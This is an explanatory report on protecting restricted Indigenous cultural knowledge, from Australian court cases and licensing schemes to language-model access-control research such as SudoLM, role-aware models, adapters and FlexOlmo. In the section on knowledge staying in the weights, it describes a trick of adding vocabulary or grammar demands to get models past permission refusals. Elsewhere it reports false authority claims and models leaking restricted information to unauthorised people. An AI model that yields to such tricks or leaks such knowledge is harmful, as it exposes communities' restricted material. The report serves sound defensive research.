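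Sjoberg, in *Hindmarsh bridge victory turns sour*, reports that Tickner left the envelopes closed out of respect for the women's culture. A woman on his staff read the contents, and in July 1994 he banned the bridge for 25 years. The developers challenged the ban, and in February 1995 a Federal Court judge overturned it. The minister lost his appeal that December. The grounds, according to *Judgement*, a commentary from Bond University, were that the public notice was inadequate and that the minister had not personally considered the women's information enough. The commentary adds that procedural rules meant to benefit everyone can cause injustice to Indigenous people in this way.

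In March 1995 someone mistakenly delivered the envelopes to Ian McLachlan, the opposition's environment spokesman. Kartinyeri said publicly that she was outraged a man had gained access to them. She got the envelopes back in January 1996 and destroyed them, along with all her copies, and their contents never became public.

Some Ngarrindjeri people denied that any secret women's knowledge existed. A South Australian royal commission agreed in December 1995, reporting that supporters of the claim had invented it to stop the bridge. Kartinyeri and several other women who defended the tradition did not give evidence to the commission, but testified when the developers sued for their losses. Justice John von Doussa rejected the developers' claim in August 2001. *'A victory for all indigenous people'* (Newnam, 2001) quotes him as "not satisfied that the restricted women's knowledge was fabricated".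 By then federal legislation had cleared the way for the bridge.

Partway through that trial, the judge had to decide whether Fergie must tell the court what was in the envelopes. According to his ruling, the Federal Court of Australia's *Chapman v Luminis Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2000), Ngarrindjeri tradition confined the knowledge to Ngarrindjeri women whom its holders trusted. In exceptional cases the holders could let someone else receive it, even a man who was not Aboriginal, if that would help to protect the tradition. The judge found that the women had implicitly given this permission to the minister, Tickner, so he could have read the envelopes without breaking the rule he was trying to respect.

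The permission covered one man and one purpose. It did not extend to male barristers or to the judge. The knowledge remained protected even though a few outsiders had received it.

A South Australian law made it an offence to "divulge" Aboriginal tradition in breach of that tradition, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or six months in prison. The developers argued that nobody could divulge what Fergie, Saunders and two assistants already knew. The judge disagreed because the knowledge was still secret from almost everyone, but he thought the argument would have had merit if the knowledge had been in the public domain. He did not have to decide that point, so his remark is not a ruling. It does suggest that even a law meant to protect restricted knowledge might not apply to knowledge in a book that anyone can buy.

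### Evidence for one gender only

The judge nevertheless required the evidence. Fergie had objected that speaking would offend Ngarrindjeri women's customs, break the South Australian law and betray the women who had trusted her. The court declared that the state law did not apply to witnesses in the trial. It then found that the need for relevant evidence outweighed the public interest in confidentiality, but it set conditions. The witnesses would speak in a closed court with one female lawyer for each group of parties, and nobody could pass on what they said without a further order.

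Australian courts had used similar arrangements in disputes over land. When Warumungu people claimed land in the Northern Territory, the commissioner hearing the claim wanted confidential evidence that custodians had given a government authority about sacred sites. He proposed to hear it in private, with only a few lawyers, staff and researchers present, and to allow its use only for that claim. In 1986 the full Federal Court upheld his decision. It accepted that disclosure could discourage custodians from speaking to the authority, but found that the conditions removed much of that risk.

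Western Australia v Ward, a native title case, raised the question in 1997 of whether a court could limit evidence to people of one gender. Native title is how Australian law recognises rights in land under traditional law and custom. In 2000, the Federal Court of Australia cited the case as an example of how far its power to restrict an audience extends.

That power does not cover the choice of judge. The Prime Minister can appoint a minister of the appropriate sex to decide a heritage application, but parties in court "must take the judge as they find him or her". The women's evidence about Hindmarsh Island would therefore come before a male judge, who warned that one male lawyer for each party might also need to hear the gist of it. So even the most careful version of this procedure breaks the custodians' rule to some extent without their consent.

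A holder-specific restriction works as well as it does in court because the court knows who has received the information and can punish anyone who discloses it. A judge can apply such a restriction to six lawyers, but not to the readers of a published book.

### Why the community rarely owns the copyright

Copyright continues after publication, but it usually belongs to the person who made the recording, took the photograph or wrote the words down. If a woman sang a song she had known all her life for a visiting researcher in 1960, the researcher would usually own the copyright in the tape. Anderson and colleagues call this a colonial legacy of copyright law, whose ideas of an "author" and an "original work" do not fit knowledge a community has inherited. They recommend that institutions transfer copyright to communities wherever possible.

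An Australian case from 1998, Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles, tested whether a clan could share in the copyright in an artist's work. John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist from Arnhem Land, had painted a waterhole with his clan's permission. The painting has an inside meaning that only initiated people know. A company imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied it and had sold more than half by the time he sued. The company admitted infringing his copyright, but George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu person, continued with a separate claim that the clan also had an interest in it.

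The Federal Court of Australia rejected the clan's claim. Under the Copyright Act the author owns the copyright, and people count as joint authors only if they contribute skill and labour to the work itself, not just the knowledge behind it. The court also declined to infer that the artist meant to hold the painting in trust for the clan. He had sold it and kept the money, and nobody said this was against custom. A book had also reproduced the painting, apparently with permission, which ruled out any argument that the image itself was too secret for private ownership.

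The clan did gain some protection, because the court held that the artist was a fiduciary, a person whom the law requires to look after someone else's interests. He could sell his work, but he could not exploit it in ways that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to act against people who copied it without permission. Because he had done so, the court dismissed the clan's case. If he had refused, the clan could have gone to court itself.

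This duty comes from the trust between an artist and the people who let him use their knowledge. A company that downloads a photograph of the painting has no such relationship with the clan. The remedy also requires a copyright that is still in force, which many of the oldest recordings lack. Copyright in the Passamaquoddy cylinders of 1890 has expired, so copyright law no longer prevents anyone from copying the songs.

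Traditional Knowledge Labels were designed partly for this gap, but they have no legal force of their own. A Creative Commons licence, a standard form many authors use to let the public reuse their work, has legal force because a copyright holder grants it and can sue someone who breaks its terms. Local Contexts explains that a community does not need to hold copyright to use a Label. Communities can therefore label almost anything, including material in the public domain, but they may have no legal right to enforce when someone ignores a Label.

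### What Article 31 and the CARE principles claim

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is much broader than copyright law. It gives Indigenous peoples a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage and traditional knowledge, along with their intellectual property over both. It covers oral traditions, designs, medicines and performing arts, among many other things. The right belongs to peoples, so it does not depend on finding an individual author, and it has no expiry date. The article makes no exception for published material, but it also does not set out how a people could regain control of something that strangers have already copied.

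The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 2007 with 144 states in favour. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Janke and colleagues report that Canada has passed a law to implement it and Australia has not. A community in Australia can therefore cite Article 31 in a negotiation but cannot sue a company merely for breaching it. The Australian government has been working towards a separate law on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property since a scoping study in 2022, and Janke and colleagues expect one within a few years.

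The CARE principles apply similar ideas to data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network led by Indigenous people, released the principles in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four FAIR conditions while the people it describes have no say in who reuses it. The Havasupai Tribe in Arizona sued Arizona State University after researchers reused data from the tribe in other studies without consent. Under CARE, the tribe would have had authority over those later uses as well as the first one.

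CARE is not law either. Research funders, publishers and archives can require the people they work with to follow it, but a company that gathers public web pages needs nothing from them, so it does not have to agree.

### What AI developers have collected

Nobody outside the companies can say how much restricted cultural material the largest models have absorbed. Developers seldom publish full lists of their training data, and a list of web addresses would not show which pages a custodian regards as restricted. Such material can reach a model through Wikipedia, which developers routinely train on, and through large collections of web pages, which include museum catalogues, digitised books and old journals. Janke and her co-authors include use in AI systems without consent among the risks of open platforms, but they do not measure how often it happens.

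There are firmer numbers for speech, although they concern language in general and not restricted knowledge. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model it released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori. Automatic language labels are sometimes wrong, so the true amount may be smaller.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has tried to keep its recordings out of such collections. It gathered about 300 hours of Māori speech from volunteers in ten days and used them to build its own speech recognition. It shares data under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, and describes itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. People who want to use the data must ask, and their work should benefit Māori.

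In effect, this is a holder-specific restriction that also depends on purpose. Te Hiku can enforce it because it has the only full copy of the collection and can refuse to share it. A licence cannot enforce such a restriction on a book or web page already in circulation, or stop a company from finding other Māori speech online.

### Do AI developers read Labels?

There is no evidence that any large AI developer reads Labels when it collects training data. The 2026 guidance from Creative Commons and Local Contexts describes Labels in museum catalogues, research repositories and publications, but no arrangement with an AI company. Developers disclose little about how they select data, so one might be reading Labels without saying so.

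A developer's program could look for a Label's identifier before copying a page, but it would find a Label only where somebody had added one. If a museum labels a photograph and a blog has an unlabelled copy, the program would still collect the blog's copy. A museum can also connect its website to the Local Contexts system so that a Label's wording updates whenever the community changes it, but the new wording does not reach a model that has already been trained on the page.

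The 2026 guidance mostly covers how institutions should combine Labels and Notices with copyright licences, and it mentions machine learning only briefly. It advises institutions to add a Notice whether or not a work is still in copyright. The two organisations agree that heritage should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary", even though Creative Commons licences exist to make sharing easier.

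When a licence allows reuse but a Label does not, the guidance leaves the people involved to discuss the conflict. A museum curator can do that, but a program that collects millions of images cannot discuss each one. If it checks only the licence, it will take the image despite the Label. The guidance does not give developers the default they would need for such conflicts, such as leaving the item out until somebody has settled the matter.

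### What Wikimedia Australia proposes

Wikipedia matters here because many other systems copy it. Wikimedia Australia, a charity that supports Wikipedia and its sister projects, commissioned a guide for volunteers who write about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. The guide asks them to consider, before using a source, who has the authority to tell the story, where the source came from and what harm it might do. The guide is advisory, and editors who follow it must still obey Wikipedia's existing policies.

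The July 2026 white paper proposes a fuller protocol, led by Indigenous people and written with help from communities across Australia. It also lists changes for later discussion, including cultural warnings on pages, a process for flagging or removing material, a procedure for secret and sacred content, and rules about AI reuse. The most radical idea is to remove Creative Commons licences from Indigenous content. Wikipedia's licences are irrevocable, so this change could affect future contributions, but people who already have copies would keep their permission to use them.

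Some of this can be done without new software. At the University of British Columbia, organisers of a project on Indigenous writers asked living authors for permission before creating or expanding articles about them, and let them point out mistakes. Asking permission is practical for a biography, where the person to ask is obvious, but much harder for a ceremony that several communities share or whose custodians disagree.

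The white paper acknowledges that Wikimedia's platforms cannot fully restrict access to material once it is published there. Wikipedia shows every reader the same article, so its editors can at most apply a content restriction, and the people entitled to the knowledge would have to get it elsewhere. The paper leaves open how much authority communities should have when editors dispute a removal. Changing Wikimedia policy often requires agreement among volunteers around the world, which can take a long time, and any passage they eventually delete may already be in the training data of models in daily use.

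## Can a model learn to answer some people and refuse others?

A developer whose model has already learned restricted knowledge can still try to control who gets it from the model. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline a question no matter who asks. In role-conditioned refusal, the developer adds a sign of the user's standing, such as a password or job title, to the model's input, and the model learns to answer the question only when the right sign is present.

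### How SudoLM works

SudoLM, a method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides a model's parametric knowledge into public knowledge, available to everyone, and privileged knowledge, available only to authorised users. These users get a secret key that works as a password. It consists of ten tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads as single units. Liu and colleagues pick the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary so that nobody would type the key by accident.

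The key goes in the system prompt, text that comes before the user's message and usually contains the operator's instructions. When the researchers put the key in the user's message instead, the model treated it as a jumble of Spanish, German and Russian and offered to decipher it.

The model learns what the key means through preference training on pairs of answers, one detailed and one declining, as in ordinary refusal training. But here the preferred answer to a privileged question depends on the key. If the key is present, the detailed reply is the preferred answer. If the key is missing, the preference flips and the refusal wins. For public questions the detailed reply always wins. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

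loss = −log σ( β [ log( f(y₁ | p) / f₀(y₁ | p) ) − log( f(y₂ | p) / f₀(y₂ | p) ) ] )

Here p is the prompt, with or without the key, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. f(y | p) is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and f₀(y | p) is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable than in the copy and the rejected answer less probable. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49. The total loss adds the losses for public and privileged questions.

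Liu and colleagues considered two simpler designs. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but would have to maintain all of them. Or a filter could check a single model's answers, but it might block a whole answer because one part was privileged, even if public knowledge would have been enough to answer the question.

### What the SudoLM tests found

In the first test, all medical knowledge was privileged. The researchers used about 7,320 real questions from an online forum where patients write to doctors, held out a fifth of them for testing, and added 1,000 questions on other subjects. The version of SudoLM based on Meta's Llama 3 8B answered every question it was permitted to answer (100% recall), and 99.67% of the detailed answers it gave were permitted (99.67% precision). A model that answers everything would have 60% precision on this test, so two-fifths of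 the questions called for a refusal. SudoLM wrongly answered about one in 200 of those.

The second test used 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors, whom no model could have read about before. The researchers first taught the model about all 200, then made a tenth of them privileged. The Llama 3 version scored 98.88% for precision and 95.30% for recall. Only 400 of the 4,400 test questions called for a refusal, so precision could be high even if the model answered many of them. The scores imply that it answered about 43, or 11%. The figure was about 17% for the smaller Llama 2 version and 1% for the larger.

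The second test is closer to what a community would need, because a story that belongs to one family may look much like the neighbours' stories. The 20 restricted authors also looked much like the other 180, whereas medical questions differ from other questions in obvious ways.

The researchers tested security with wrong keys of five, ten and twenty random tokens, using ten keys of each length, and the model refused every privileged question. This rules out lucky guesses, but an authorised user is more likely to share or lose the key than a stranger is to guess it. The researchers did not test nearly correct keys or questions reworded to get around the refusal.

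SudoLM has only two levels of access and one fixed key, so it has the same weakness as a single gate. A pharmacist who got the key for the drug reference would also get access to the women's recording. The key carries no information about purpose or season.

### More than one kind of permission

The obvious extension is to give different users different permissions. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained SudoLM, replacing its single secret key with separate permission labels for questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The three models they tested answered 4–18% of the questions when users had no permission, and 79–100% when users had a valid permission for the wrong subject. The models had learned to detect that a user had some permission, but not to check whether it covered the subject of the question.

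That comparison may be unfair to SudoLM, which Liu and colleagues designed for a single key. The retrained versions also did badly with authorised users, answering correctly only 24–35% of the time, so the training may have failed.

Li and colleagues' own method has the model write out a check before it answers: which permission the question requires, which permission the user has, and whether they match. With this method, models answered at most 0.14% of questions from users with the wrong permission. To test whether the check controlled the answer, the researchers inserted a false statement into it, for example that an authorised user's permission did not match, and the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%.

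*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tested job titles instead of subject labels. The researchers invented two organisations with 20 roles each, and software placed the user's role in front of every question. The best system made the right decision 90% of the time, but it only classified requests as allowed or denied. Among models that wrote the answer or refusal themselves, the best accuracy was 80% on one dataset and 85% on the other.

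Most of these systems refused almost everyone whose role did not exist in the organisation. They did much worse with people who had a real role but the wrong one, correctly refusing about 70% of them on average. This second case matters most for communities. The woman and her brother both belong to the community, so a system that mainly detects outsiders would give both of them access to the women's recording.

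The researchers also could not add or change a role after training. An archive can edit a user's profile on the day of her initiation, but this kind of model would need retraining if the community created a new category.

### Prompting, checking and fine-tuning compared

Researchers can measure mistakes exactly with databases, because a rule can list the tables and columns each role may see. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) added four roles to each database in two existing collections, Spider and BIRD. A model received a question in ordinary English, along with the user's role and permissions, and had to write a database query or refuse.

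The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single prompt told the model to check the permissions and answer. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples from Spider. The refusal scores below combine the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1.

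| Design | Mistral-7B, Spider | Mistral-7B, BIRD | GPT-4o-mini, Spider | GPT-4o-mini, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.599 | 0.552 | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| Separate check | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| Fine-tuning on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning gave the best score on the kind of database the model had been trained on, but much of the gain disappeared on BIRD. The separate check held up better. All three designs got worse as the policies got longer. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini with a separate check scored 0.90 with short policies and 0.69 with long ones.

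These are small or old models, and current ones would probably score higher. But an ordinary program could enforce the rule without making any of these mistakes, which is a more basic reason not to rely on a model here. Klisura and colleagues used such a program to work out the correct decisions, by comparing the tables and columns a question needs with those the role may see. A language model would be more useful for rules that nobody has written down so precisely, but the benchmark contains none.

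### Do models keep track of who should know what?

Unwritten rules require judgement about what each person knows or may be told. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested part of this judgement in October 2026 with 480 short scenes. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics saying in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, but it also has a record of the languages the character speaks, so it should say that the character did not understand. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, instead had the character mention a mirror in the warehouse.

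A model might name the right object by chance, so Zhang paired each scene with a twin that had a different hidden fact and subtracted the rate at which models mentioned the twin's fact. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above this baseline, and from speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above it.

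The models had mostly understood the scene. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where models got this right, the leak was still 68.4 points. In some replies, the character said that it couldn't understand a word and then named the place.

Leading proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when it had only the list of languages, but 3 points when Zhang let it reason for longer. Models can therefore learn to respect such boundaries, but some do so only when the information is in a particular format. Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's description, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from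 0 to 21 after several changes at once. A developer who tests only one format could easily wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could perceive. This reduced the average leak in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero, and the characters could still talk about everything they were supposed to know.

The scenes concern what a speaker can know rather than what a listener is allowed to hear, and the secret was in the prompt instead of the weights. But *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between knowing a rule and acting on it. The researchers collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and tested each one with direct and indirect questions. A direct question asks, for instance, whether one can give a green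 hat to a Chinese man, which is taboo because the hat suggests that his wife is unfaithful. An indirect question asks for ordinary help with something that would break the taboo, without mentioning it.

In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but still broke it in 68% of cases, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did so in 63%. The direct questions had yes-or-no answers, so the models could have guessed some correctly, which would exaggerate the gap between recognising a taboo and respecting it. These are also older models, and the taboos concern conduct such as gifts and greetings rather than who may know a story. Still, the result suggests that asking a model to state a community's rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

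Training narrowed the gap. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 63% to 22% after the researchers fine-tuned it on indirect questions and material from a survey of people's values. When they trained it on the indirect questions alone, it began to label things as taboo when they weren't, and its accuracy on direct questions fell from 76% to 69%. A model trained this way to protect women's songs might also refuse to discuss public ones.

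*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) examines whether models consider if the listener is entitled to the information. One model played a person with private information while another tried to get it. In one scenario, a student is owed a refund and the billing office needs his bank details, but a fellow student asks for them. In another type of scenario, the person asking is the member of staff who needs the details. All four models tested gave the information to the rightful recipient every time. But they also gave it to people with no right to it when somebody else had a real need for it. When nobody needed the information and the person asking had no relevant role, Gemini 2.5 Flash always withheld it.

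The scenarios differed in several ways, so the study cannot prove that the real need caused the mistakes. If it did, models could make the same mistakes with restricted cultural knowledge. A court may need evidence about a women's ceremony for a land claim, but that does not entitle every researcher working on the claim to hear it.

### The model cannot check who is asking

In one of Ebead and colleagues' simulated conversations, a scammer posing as an immigration officer asks a woman, played by a model, for her Social Security number. She asks for an official way to verify his identity. He replies that she must give him the number to access the secure portal, and that any delay will endanger her immigration status. She gives it to him. She was right to ask for verification, but her only evidence was what he told her.

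*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives a list of authorised users and an instruction to "always verify the user's identity and role". But a model that receives only text can only compare a name with the list, so it cannot check whether the person typing is the person named.

Training can make a model less likely to rely on what users say about themselves. Almheiri and colleagues began forbidden questions with false claims, such as that the user was authorised to ask as chief executive. A model without special training resisted 70% of these attempts, and one trained on similar examples resisted 87%. This training teaches the model to follow the role the software supplies rather than the user's claim. If the software supplies the wrong role, the model cannot detect the error.

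A secret key does not solve the problem either, because it proves only that the user has the key. A woman might give hers to her brother, or he might find it on a shared computer. Neighbours might notice a false claim made at the Warumungu archive, but they would not see one made to a model that anyone can use online. The model therefore needs something outside it, such as a login, to establish who the user is.

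### The knowledge stays in the weights

Even with a perfect identity check, role-conditioned refusal leaves the restricted knowledge in the model. SudoLM has to work this way, because an authorised user could not unlock knowledge that training had removed. *No More, No Less* (2026) notes more generally that leaving information out of a model's prompt removes nothing from its weights.

Unauthorised users can sometimes still get restricted knowledge out of a model. Li and colleagues asked their retrained SudoLM models privileged questions with added demands about vocabulary or grammar, a known trick for getting past refusals. The share of these questions answered for users without permission rose from about 4% to almost 100% in the Qwen3-1.7B version, and from 18% to 66% in the Mistral version. The trick did not work on the Llama version, or on most of the models that wrote out a permission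 check first.

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Privacy Collapse*, a 2026 study, found that harmless further training can make a model worse at judging which personal details to share. An organisation that trained a model to be more helpful could damage its restrictions, and might not find out until somebody received an answer they should not have had.

Custodians may object even if no unauthorised user gains access, because the developer would still have a copy of the knowledge and its staff could use the key to read it. Removing only the restricted knowledge is difficult because it is entangled with the model's general abilities, as *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Some researchers therefore try to keep the two apart from the start by training restricted knowledge into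 separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that an operator can leave out.

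## Can restricted knowledge be kept in a separate part of a model?

Suppose a health clinic fine-tunes a language model on all its records. Doctors, nurses, office staff and patients may each read different files, but the model learns from every file and answers everyone from the same weights. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) use a clinic like this to show how a model can undo access rules that worked well for the files. They call a set of records that all require the same credentials a security domain. Ordinary training mixes the clinic's several security domains.

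A model can leak a file without repeating it word for word. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a company model that has learned confidential pay policies from the personnel department. An employee outside the department might get a paraphrase of them without trying. A filter that looks for identity numbers or copied sentences would miss the paraphrase, because it cannot tell which training documents an answer came from. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, also works badly here. A pay policy may appear in hundreds of related documents, and hiding the influence of all of them would make the model much less useful.

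### Training only on what every user may read

Bhatt and colleagues argue that a person should be allowed to use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to read every document used to fine-tune it. The model then cannot reveal anything from those documents that the person was not already allowed to read.

The rule can leave very little to train on. We can add a fourth document, a town history that anyone may read, to the earlier example of the woman, her brother and the pharmacist.

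| | Women's recording (transcript) | Family story | Drug reference | Town history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Brother | no | yes | no | yes |
| Pharmacist | no | no | yes | yes |

If a developer trained a model on all four documents, nobody could use it. A model for all three people could learn only the town history. The siblings could share a model trained on the family story and the town history, but only the woman could use one that also included the women's recording.

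Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the model that covers the most pairs of a user and a document. Here that is the siblings' model, which covers four pairs because it has two users and two documents. The woman's own model and the model for everyone cover three pairs each. This choice leaves the pharmacist with no model and the women's recording out of training. Giving all three people everything they may read would take three models, and a large company could not afford a separate model for every employee.

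Finding the best choice is also a hard computing problem when there are thousands of users and documents. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own files, uses a shortcut. For each existing access list, it finds all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds to the list any other users who may read all of those documents. This works well in a company where a few groups control most of the files, but it would work less well in an archive where many items have their own lists of named users.

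### How a low-rank adapter works

Another option is to share one general model and store what it learns from each security domain in a separate part, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA).

A model contains many grids of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, some grids have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights each. An adapter leaves the original grid W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

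new grid = W + B × A

If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, their product is the same size as W. But A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. "Low-rank" refers to the narrow dimension they share, which is 8 here.

During fine-tuning, the training program changes only A and B, so everything the model learns from the new text goes into the adapter, and nobody has to find where a particular fact is stored. If the operator leaves the adapter out, the grid is exactly W again, as though the model had never seen the text. Because adapters are small, an operator can keep many of them beside one base model and choose between them for each question.

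### How many adapters does each design need?

Jayaraman and colleagues place their model inside a larger system that checks each user's credentials and lists the domains that person may use. The system attaches this list to every question, and users cannot edit it. The researchers tested three ways to choose adapters based on the list.

In the Activate design, each domain has its own adapter. If a user has access to several domains, the system switches on all the matching adapters and averages their effects. The adapters interfere with one another, and the answers became very poor when more than two were on at once.

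Merge combines the weights of the same adapters in advance, without further training, to produce an adapter for each group of domains that some user may need. Union instead trains a new adapter from scratch on the combined records of each group. Both designs require the operator to know beforehand which combinations of domains users will have.

With n domains, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, so the largest number of adapters each design could need is as follows.

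| Design | Trained adapters | Merged adapters | Total for 3 domains | Total for 10 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | n | none | 3 | 10 |
| Merge | n | 2ⁿ − n − 1 | 7 | 1,023 |
| Union | 2ⁿ − 1 | none | 7 | 1,023 |

With ten domains, Union could include each domain's records in the training data for 512 different adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer, since most combinations of domains wouldn't match anyone's job.

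### Relevant responses and access advantage

Jayaraman and colleagues call a response relevant if the model produces it using only the weights trained on the user's own domains and any shared weights that belong to no domain. A system enforces access correctly if every response to every user is relevant. All three designs meet this definition, provided the software selects the right adapters.

Software can have bugs, so the researchers also propose a measure that an auditor could use, called access advantage. The auditor asks a question about one domain while posing as a user who may see it, then asks the same question as a user who may see only other domains. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1, for instance for accuracy:

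access advantage = average of (score with the right domain − score with a wrong domain)

If the model answers 70% of questions correctly with the right adapter and 20% with a wrong one, the access advantage is 0.5.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five collections, each with three to ten domains. When users had one domain, the largest gap in accuracy was about 0.5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When users had two domains, Union did much better than the other designs. On SimpleQA, the Llama version had a gap of 0.59 with Union, 0.20 with Activate and 0.18 with Merge. On a collection of news articles, the gaps were 0.24, 0.03 and 0.04 for Union, Activate and Merge respectively.

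A small gap can mean that a model is leaking, or that authorised users are getting bad answers, as happened when adapters interfered with one another. The researchers therefore added a second test, which used statistical methods to distinguish an active domain's training text from the text of other domains. A score of 1 means the methods always told the two apart, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one active domain, the scores were between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the five collections, so the system was switching adapters as intended.

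The fifth collection, PubMedQA, contains questions about medical research. The researchers used software to sort its material into ten domains by similarity. The gap in answer quality was close to zero, meaning that an adapter trained on one domain was about as useful for questions about another. Similarly, if two clans have their own versions of a story, an adapter trained on one clan's version might help a model answer questions about the other's, even though the system had kept their records strictly apart.

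The designs also have practical limits. Jayaraman and colleagues write that their approach does not support deep hierarchies of domains with arbitrary overlaps, and that with more than a handful of domains, either the answers get worse or training becomes expensive.

### Other ways to combine the parts

Almheiri and colleagues describe an earlier system, AdapterSwap, that gives each access level its own adapter and, when a user asks a question, combines the adapters that user is allowed to use. They point out that the operator has to maintain all these adapters, whereas their own role-aware models keep everything in one set of weights. AdapterSwap's separation is firmer, though, since the role-aware models sometimes answered users whose role did not permit it.

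*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) describes a way to use several adapters without training anything to choose between them. The system retrieves suitable adapters, gives each a similarity score, and uses the scores to merge their responses. On two datasets it matched or beat the best existing methods of mixing adapters.

*DOMBA* (Segal, 2025) combines the predictions of two whole models, trained on documents from different access levels, using an average that stays close to the smaller value. Suppose a restricted name appears only in the first model's documents. The first model might give the name a probability of 0.9 as the next word, and the second 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.45, so the name would probably appear. The harmonic mean, one of the averages Segal suggests, is about 0.002. The combined model can therefore use what both models have learned but rarely reveals what only one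 has learned. The average is the same whoever is asking, so a holder-specific restriction would also need a way to give the name to the people allowed to have it.

### FlexOlmo and modules that owners can withdraw

An adapter still requires someone to hand the restricted text to whoever trains it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model whose data owners can do the training themselves and share only the resulting weights. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model with several alternative sets of feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router that decides which experts process each token. The researchers built it in four steps:

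1. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each data owner received this model, added a second copy of its feed-forward layers, and trained only that copy on private data. The rest of the public model stayed fixed, which kept the owners' experts similar enough to work together later.
3. Each owner also trained a short list of numbers describing the kind of text that suits its expert.
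4. The researchers put the experts together and used the lists to build the router, which chooses four of the eight experts for each token.

The experiment used seven collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, in place of real owners' private data. The finished model had 37 billion weights and averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data apart therefore reduced quality somewhat, but not by a great deal.

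An owner can withdraw by having the operator delete the owner's expert and the matching part of the router. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. The deletion removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, because training on that data never changed any other weights.

People may be able to extract some of an expert's training text while the expert is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, let it try ten times to continue each one, and counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, compared with 1.6% from a single model trained on the mathematics collection and 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on it. The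 test did not count paraphrases, so these figures may understate what people could learn. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy when they train their experts.

A publisher that wants to protect the value of a large collection might accept that 0.7%, but a community with one secret story would find it harder to accept if people who should not know the story could use the expert.

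### Steering what a model learns during training

Adapters and FlexOlmo's experts are added to an existing model. Developers can also try to keep restricted knowledge in one part of the base model while they train it. In a technique called gradient routing, they label the restricted text in advance, and training on that text changes only a chosen group of weights. Training on other text can change the remaining weights. Afterwards, the developers can keep the chosen weights for authorised users and set them to zero for everyone else.

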